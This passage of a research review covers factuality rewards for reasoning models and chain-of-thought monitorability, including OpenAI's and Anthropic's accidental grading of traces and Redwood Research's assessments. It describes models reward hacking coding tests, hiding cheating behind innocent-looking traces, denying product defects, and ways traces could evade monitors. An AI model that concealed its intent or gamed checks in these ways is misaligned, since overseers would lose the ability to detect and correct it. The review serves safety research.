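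| None (original model) | 48 | 88.8 | – | 66 | 90.8 | – |
| Usefulness | 53 | 86.7 | 34 / 28 | 76 | 91.8 | 76 / 6 |
| Correctness | 50 | 88.8 | 33 / 27 | 84 | 89.5 | 79 / 7 |
| Both | 59 | 91.6 | 43 / 20 | 86 | 94.9 | 85 / 3 |

The combination did best on every measure. The correctness reward alone made almost no difference to correctness on the search queries. On CRUD it produced 18 more fully correct answers than the original model, but the average share of correct sentences fell. In the 16 answers that still had errors, an average of about 66% of sentences must therefore have been false, compared with 27% in the original model's 34 flawed answers. Shorter answers would explain this, because one false sentence is a larger share of a short answer.

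### Scoring the share of supported claims

One sentence can contain several facts, so many graders use a language model to split the answer into atomic claims. A search retrieves evidence for each claim, and a model decides whether the evidence supports it. If the evidence supports F of T claims, the score is the factual precision, F/T.

As with some step graders, a model can raise its score by saying less. An answer whose 4 claims are all supported scores 100%, while one with 18 of its 20 claims supported scores 90%, even though it contains 14 more correct facts.

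Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, add counterweights for detail and relevance. Their reward for a correctly formatted response is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero, but it also penalizes short answers. The 4-claim answer scores 4/5, or 0.80, and the 20-claim answer scores 18/21, or 0.86, so the ranking is reversed even before the second term is added. With λ at 0.1, that term adds 0.16 to the short answer's score and 0.29 to the long one's.

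The third term is needed because true statements can be irrelevant to the question. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A model could even answer every question with the same accurate encyclopedia article.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write a trace and then an answer. They graded the facts only in the answer, and the trace just had to be inside the right tags. The table gives averages over six tests:

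| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

Rewarding precision alone made the answers here less relevant. It did not shorten them, perhaps because of the extra 1 in the denominator. Adding the detail reward raised both factual measures but made the answers even less relevant, because the model filled them with general truths. The version that Chen and colleagues present as their main result has no separate detail reward. An older method, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, reached almost the same precision (67.8%), but the judge preferred its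 answers only 37.8% of the time.

Models did all of this grading, without human checks. Chen and colleagues used different grading models for training and testing, which reduced the risk that the trained model had merely learned to score well with one grader. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training. It also rewards general quality and format, and penalizes length to discourage padding.

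### Rewarding "I don't know"

A model that doesn't know an answer can guess or say "I don't know". If training gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, so guessing is never worse. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives "I don't know" 0 points instead. If the chance of being right is p, a guess scores p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average, so guessing scores higher than "I don't know" only if p is above one half.

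They trained ordinary 7- and 8-billion-parameter models with GRPO and graded only the answer. These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of questions, with search results supplied:

| Training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Imitation of right answers | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Two-level reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Three-level reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

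Compared with the two-level reward, the three-level reward lowered the share of right answers by 8 points and the share of wrong answers by 29 points. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether a wrong answer is worse than no answer, as it is for a paracetamol dose but not for a pub quiz.

Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for declining, which move the break-even point to 25% and 75%. They conclude that 0 is best, but their measure of truthfulness is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so it also gives declining 0 points. On one of the four sets, the model trained with 0 scored 37.2 and the one trained with 0.5 scored 34.7. If the measure gave half a point for declining, the model trained with 0.5 would lead by 51.6 to 49.2.

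The answer checker also matters. When a simple rule-based program replaced the language model that checked answers, the trained model declined to answer about 96% of questions and got none right. The program probably rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly, which would have made any attempt to answer seem too risky.

Adding a reward for the quality of the reasoning did not improve truthfulness. One version multiplied the answer's reward by 1 plus the reasoning score. When the answer is wrong, this penalizes better reasoning more heavily, because perfect reasoning turns a reward of −1 into −2. Another version added the reasoning score to the answer's reward. It improved the reasoning (59.1 versus 56.6) but lowered truthfulness slightly, from 37.2 to 36.1.

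### Grading the facts in the trace

Two other experiments check facts in the trace itself. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) splits the trace into atomic claims and rewards the share that an outside knowledge source supports. A right answer earns another 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. Correct formatting adds 1 point, and incorrect formatting subtracts 1. A guess with probability p of being right earns 3p − 1 points on average, so it beats a refusal only if p is above two thirds.

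They trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and tested it on 300 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions:

| Reward | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) | Right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.0 | 20.3 | 1.7 |
| Format | 74.0 | 24.0 | 2.0 |
| Format and trace facts | 80.7 | 17.3 | 2.0 |
| Format and answer | 60.7 | 37.3 | 2.0 |
| All three | 57.7 | 40.7 | 1.7 |
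| All three, but −1 for refusing | 78.7 | 20.3 | 1.0 |

The full reward cut wrong answers by 20 points, but that entire drop came from the model refusing to answer more often. The model still got only five questions right, and about 97% of the answers it gave were wrong. Grading the trace's facts without grading the answer did not reduce errors. Adding the trace reward to the answer reward lowered errors by 3 points on this test but raised them from 41.0% to 58.3% on a Chinese version. Ren and colleagues attribute the improvement to supervising the trace, but judging by the table, the reward for refusing is the more likely cause. The TruthRL reward, which ignores the trace, did almost as well on the same model, cutting wrong answers from 62.5% to 50.7% over five runs, compared with 48.3% for KnowRL.

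The trace reward may have other benefits. Together with the format reward, it gave the best score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions (47.5%, up from 40.9%).

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, grade each sentence of the trace as supported by the evidence (1), neutral (0) or contradicted (−1). They add the average grade to the answer's reward, then adjust the training signal for each sentence. If the paracetamol trace with the 5,000 mg maximum gets an advantage of 1 because its answer is right, ordinary GRPO reinforces the whole trace. If the evidence includes the leaflet, this method changes the false sentence's advantage to −1 and leaves the others at 1. It also reinforces supported sentences in attempts with a negative advantage. That could teach a model to add true but useless statements, since the rule doesn't consider relevance.

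With this method, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and from 35.7% to 75.5% on MATH500. Much of the gain in mathematics presumably came from the 8,000 mathematics problems in the training set. The method also beat ordinary GRPO on the same data, in mathematics and at recognising false answers. This is better evidence for grading the trace than KnowRL provides. However, training requires passages that contain the relevant facts.

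### Whether reasoning training increases hallucination

A model hallucinates when it presents a false or unsupported claim as fact. Several comparisons suggest that reasoning models do this more often than non-reasoning models. Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's factual precision on long answers was 10 points below DeepSeek-V3's, and QwQ-32B's was 13 points below Qwen2.5-32B's. Li and Ng report similar results on three other tests, but in their table OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o on all three.

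Some of their lowest scores may not measure knowledge. One test asks which of two answers is factually correct, so guessing would score about 50%. A small model distilled from R1 scored 11.6%, which is too low for ignorance to explain. One possibility is that many of its responses contained no usable choice.

The reasoning and ordinary models in these comparisons also differ in their data, rewards and other training. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, reviewed 58 sources and found none showing, under matched conditions, that a single change improved reasoning but made factual claims less reliable. They describe a comparison of 12 pairs of systems in which the training recipe made a large difference. All four pairs that combined fine-tuning on examples with reinforcement learning improved on both factual tests, while most of those that used only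 reinforcement learning or distillation got worse on both. Another survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that reinforcement learning makes models less likely to decline to answer, even when a question has no answer. A reward that treats declining as failure would have this effect.

Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off avoids differences in training. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Thinking to Recall* with two Gemini models and Qwen3-32B, and found that all three recalled more facts with reasoning on. Most of the questions were simple and needed no chain of deductions. Part of the benefit came from extra computation. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy was 20.6% without reasoning and 26.2% when its trace was replaced with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Most of the rest came from recalling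 related facts, which made the answer easier to retrieve.

More reasoning doesn't seem to cause more hallucination in general. In *HalluWorld* (2026), which tests models on an artificial grid world, GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was 4.8% both with reasoning off and at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose slightly, from 7.2% to 8.1% at maximum effort. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that reasoning models hallucinated more than others, but that giving a model a larger reasoning budget did not raise its rate. How developers trained the models therefore probably explains more of the difference between them than the length of their traces does.

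Gekhman and colleagues checked the intermediate facts in traces with a model that could search the web, and found that traces containing a false one ended in wrong answers more often. This doesn't prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer, because a model with little information about a subject is likely to get both the intermediate facts and the answer wrong. *PHRBench* (2026) comes closer to a causal test by putting hallucinated material into the context, which lowered accuracy by 7.7% on average and by 16.9% for GPT-5.2. Gekhman and colleagues also found, in a simulation, that accuracy rose when they selected only traces with no false facts from among several.

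## Accidental grading of traces at OpenAI and Anthropic

KnowRL graded traces on purpose. OpenAI tries not to grade them when it trains reasoning models, because it wants to read them for signs of misbehaviour. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had accidentally let graders see traces during training.

### The case for leaving traces ungraded

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, explains why a trace can reveal what a model intends. A model has to write out its intermediate results on hard tasks, and it often does so on easier ones too. If the reward depends only on the outcome, training doesn't penalise anything in the trace, so the trace may contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers. For example, models have written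 "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test.

In 2025, OpenAI described a monitor, a second model that it used to catch cheating by reading the traces and actions of a model in training. The model in training had to complete a program so that it passed a set of tests. It found two ways to cheat that worked in nearly all its training environments, and the monitor was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests.

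A developer might want to use this monitor as a grader. Suppose a program that passes the tests scores 1 point, and the grader deducts half a point if the trace mentions cheating. On a task the model can't solve honestly, an honest attempt scores 0, an attempt that cheats and says so in the trace scores 0.5, and one that cheats behind an innocent-looking trace scores 1. Training then favours cheating with an innocent-looking trace, which the monitor can't catch.

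*The Most Forbidden Technique*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that optimising traces directly may improve performance in the short run but "can cause a model to hide its intent". OpenAI recommended against applying strong pressure of this kind to the most capable models, and it has kept a policy against grading traces directly when training reasoning models.

Korbak and colleagues do not propose an absolute ban. They think rewarding good reasoning might make models safer, and that a developer could reasonably accept slightly less monitorable traces for a much better-behaved model. They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

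### How researchers measure monitorability

A monitorable trace need not be a complete record of the model's computation, as long as it contains what the monitor needs. One direct measure is therefore how much the trace improves a monitor's accuracy. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, compare an ideal monitor that reads the prompt and the trace with an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt. If X is the prompt, Z the trace and Y the behaviour that the monitor is looking for, the gain in accuracy δ satisfies

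0 ≤ δ ≤ √( 2 I(Y; Z | X) )

The mutual information I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the behaviour once the prompt is known. If it is 0.02 (in natural-log units), the trace can raise the ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √0.04, or 20 percentage points. A real monitor may gain less because it misunderstands the trace or doesn't recognise the behaviour as a problem.

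This measurement requires examples of misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers an easier substitute, in which a language model rates each trace for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the output). Later researchers combined the two ratings, each from 0 to 4, by taking the square root of their product. A perfectly clear trace that omits most of the reasoning might get 4 for legibility and 1 for coverage, for a combined score of 2. Because the rating model has no access to reasoning left out of the trace, a plausible but false account of how a model reached its answer could score well.

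### What OpenAI found

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that language models acting as graders had been able to read traces in some of its reinforcement learning runs. It found this with a new automated system that searches training runs for trace grading. The problem affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, but not the newer GPT-5.5.

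OpenAI showed a draft of its findings to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which published an assessment. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes two main tests:

- OpenAI compared graders that saw the trace with graders that didn't. They agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked the trace but had slightly different prompts.
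- OpenAI tracked a monitorability score through the affected stages of training, and it stayed fairly constant. The company also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the concern that the news had added about deploying these models.

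The remaining concern is that accidental grading could suppress rare but important statements. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. If the model mentioned wanting power in 0.1% of those attempts, and the grader marked down only the ones that mentioned it, the model could learn to stop mentioning it while the rest of its traces stayed the same. Comparing graders would not reveal this, because two graders with different prompts might disagree 3% of the time anyway. The monitorability score might not reveal it either.

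In this scenario, the grader would penalise 0.1% of 1.5% of the attempts, or 15 in a million. The review gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake. If the run contained ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses, 15 in a million would be 150 million tokens. Redwood argues that even this small share could amount to more training than in almost any published experiment on how quickly monitorability declines, but the argument relies on the higher figure. OpenAI keeps the real size of its runs secret for commercial reasons.

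OpenAI also graded traces deliberately in several experiments to see how much training it takes to change them. All but one had more affected samples than any of the released models, and the training was not enough to change the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the traces sounded. Redwood finds this convincing for those properties. But a model might learn to omit a rare admission much faster or more slowly than it learns to sound confident, so Redwood would like OpenAI to repeat the experiments with properties like rare admissions.

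Redwood estimates about a 3% chance that the grading suppressed evidence of bad goals. If it did, Redwood thinks the traces would probably still reveal a plan to do something damaging. The more serious harm would be losing early evidence that a model had bad goals, and later models trained partly on this model's outputs could inherit the problem. The assessment depends on trusting OpenAI, whose staff considered the scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. Redwood says the published evidence would not convince someone who assumed OpenAI had reported selectively.

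### Anthropic's repeated exposures

Anthropic had already reported a larger exposure, in which a technical error gave the reward function access to the trace in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* explains that the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. A separate error had earlier exposed fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the traces of Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to prevent this.

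These percentages measure how often the reward function received the trace, not how often the trace changed the reward. A program that checks a final number would ignore the trace, but a language model asked for an overall judgment might take it into account. The 8% figure alone therefore doesn't show how much pressure there was on the traces.

Redwood's main criticism is that Anthropic should have changed its procedures after the first error. It suggests that someone could have read 100 random samples of the input to the reward function. If 8% of inputs contain a trace, the chance that none of the 100 samples contains one is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the earlier, smaller error. To catch the smaller error, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the trace and checks whether the reward changes. It estimates that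 one person could have noticed the larger error in a few hours and set up a fairly reliable process in a couple of weeks, although it admits that it is speculating about how Anthropic works.

Redwood doesn't consider these models very dangerous, and its criticism is mostly about what the errors imply for later ones. A company that can't tell whether it has trained on a measurement can't safely rely on that measurement. Redwood acknowledges that Anthropic's safety case did not depend much on monitorability, so the company may have been more careful with the parts that mattered more. In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its traces free of such pressure. OpenAI's later disclosure showed that this is hard to confirm from outside, or even from inside, without a systematic search.

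### How traces can change without a trace grader

Redwood suspects that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning in their traces than OpenAI's do. It considers spillover, in which rewards for the output also change the trace, a more likely main cause than the accidental grading. The same network writes both, so a model that learns to avoid certain statements in its answers may start to avoid them in its traces. Redwood thinks this is especially likely with Anthropic's models because their traces and answers are not sharply distinct, and the models sometimes do their thinking in the answer.

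Korbak and colleagues also describe less direct routes. If people who rate answers can see the traces, their ratings may depend partly on the traces, and a reward model trained on those ratings could pass on this preference without being given any traces. Developers who use a monitor to find and fix flaws in training environments may also, over many training runs, select for models whose cheating the monitor doesn't detect. Anwar and colleagues found in experiments that traces could become misleading even when no reward was applied to them.

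However, rewarding only checkable answers sometimes makes traces easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that these gains depend on the training data, so a developer can't assume that leaving the trace out of the reward will preserve monitorability, let alone improve it.

Monitoring could also get harder as models become more capable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, studies two abilities that could contribute to this. The first is how well a model solves problems without a trace, which lets it do more that a monitor never sees. This ability improves as the base model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes to the network's design. The second is controllability, or how well a model follows instructions about what its trace should look like. Reinforcement learning and training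 on text written by other models can increase it.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that 13 reasoning models complied with instructions about their traces between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. A model often wrote in its trace that it was failing to comply, then continued to fail. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how well 14 models released since 2019 could answer questions without a trace. GPT-5.5 has a 50% chance of correctly answering questions that take a person about three minutes, and this time has doubled roughly every year. If the trend continued, it would reach 24 minutes three years later.

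OpenAI calls the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. They indicate what a model could do, but a monitor depends on what the model usually does. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and one that can alter its trace on request may never do so unprompted. Still, OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

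One sign that this has begun is GPT-6 Astra's reported shift away from reasoning in visible text. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 position paper that asked developers to report such changes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. If so, leaving traces alone may only slow the decline.

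### Rewarding traces for information

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that developers should train for monitorability directly. Their reward measures how much the trace helps to predict the model's own output, and no grader judges whether the trace looks acceptable.

For a prompt x, the model writes n pairs of traces and outputs. The reward for trace z_i, which came with output o_i, is

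r_i = (1 / length of o_i) × [ log P(o_i | x, z_i) − log( average of P(o_i | x, z_k) over all n traces ) ]

Suppose there are four traces and the output is a single token. The model gives that output a probability of 0.8 after the trace that produced it, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the output were equally likely after all four traces, the reward would be 0, however careful the reasoning looked. Calculating the reward doesn't require a monitor or examples of misbehaviour.

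Two additions make the method more cautious. It caps the highest rewards, so that training concentrates on the least informative traces. It also penalises the model if its output after a given trace differs greatly from what the original model would have produced. Without this penalty, the model could make its traces informative by giving ordinary words a private meaning that no monitor would understand.

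In the clearest test, the starting point was a 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained to cheat on programming tasks without revealing it in the trace. They compared their method with a version that lacked the penalty and with a reward for longer traces:

| Training | Cheating (%) | Correct programs (%) | Cheating caught (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
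| Reward for length | 64.4 | 26.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Information reward | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |
| Information reward without penalty | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |

After training with the full method, the monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating, but the share of all programs that cheated without being caught fell from about 85% to 17%. Most of this drop came from the model cheating less often. The share would have fallen to 26% even if the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of cheating. When the researchers examined why the model had improved, they found that it now wrote traces after which the starting model would also have written correct code.

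The improvement in detection was larger in a customer-support experiment. The researchers started with a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned from artificial documents to deny product defects and to conceal this in its traces. Training reduced denials from 55.6% to 24.5% of the cases with a defect, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5% before training.

The method also helped models with undamaged traces. On three safety tests, a monitor that read part of a trace became better at predicting whether the answer would be harmful. On HarmBench, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on harmful answers) rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, although the traces became shorter. On the other two tests, it rose by about 5 points.

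Other results are less impressive. When the researchers trained gpt-oss-120b to write shorter traces, its monitorability on a science test fell only from 3.79 to 3.48 on the scale of 0 to 4. They then recovered 56% of that loss, less than 0.2 points, while keeping 80% of the savings in length. On an ethics test, the share of traces with at least one step that clearly changed the answer rose from 15% to 18%, but with so few traces the difference could easily be chance.

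A model could exploit the reward by copying the answer into its trace. Anwar and colleagues removed the copied answers they could find, and the monitors did almost as well, so copying doesn't explain the gains. They have not established whether the gains survive further training or a model that tries to evade monitoring.

The reward also gives a model little reason to mention anything that doesn't affect the current output. If a model has a bad goal but answers an ordinary question normally, mentioning the goal doesn't make the answer easier to predict. Such mentions are the kind of evidence Redwood feared OpenAI's graders had suppressed. The information reward is therefore better suited to catching bad actions than to revealing bad intentions early. The Stanford group's reward for causal importance and sufficiency has a similar limit, because it also concerns the link between a trace and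 its answer.

### Grading the solution instead of the trace

Many of the reasons for grading a trace also apply to the written solution. Users need clear steps and true statements in the text they read, and a developer can reward both without showing the trace to a grader. DeepSeek's helpfulness grader for R1 read only the final summary, and proof graders such as DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier judge the proof that the model presents. A model graded this way can use guesses, fragments and dead ends in its trace without losing points for style.

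This arrangement reduces some control over the reasoning. A model could reach an answer through a false premise or a lucky guess and then write a sound solution, and the grader would reward the flawed reasoning along with the solution. For a medical recommendation, the model at least has to state its facts in the solution, where a grader can check them, but an overseer still can't tell from the solution how the model reached its conclusion.

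Spillover remains possible when one model writes both texts. Kirchner and colleagues suggested having a separate model rewrite the solution, which reduces the risk because rewards for clarity then change only that model. The developer still has to make sure that the graders receive only the rewritten text, since OpenAI and Anthropic both accidentally let graders receive traces. Developers could test for this by altering the trace and checking whether the reward changes, before every training run as well as after something has gone wrong.
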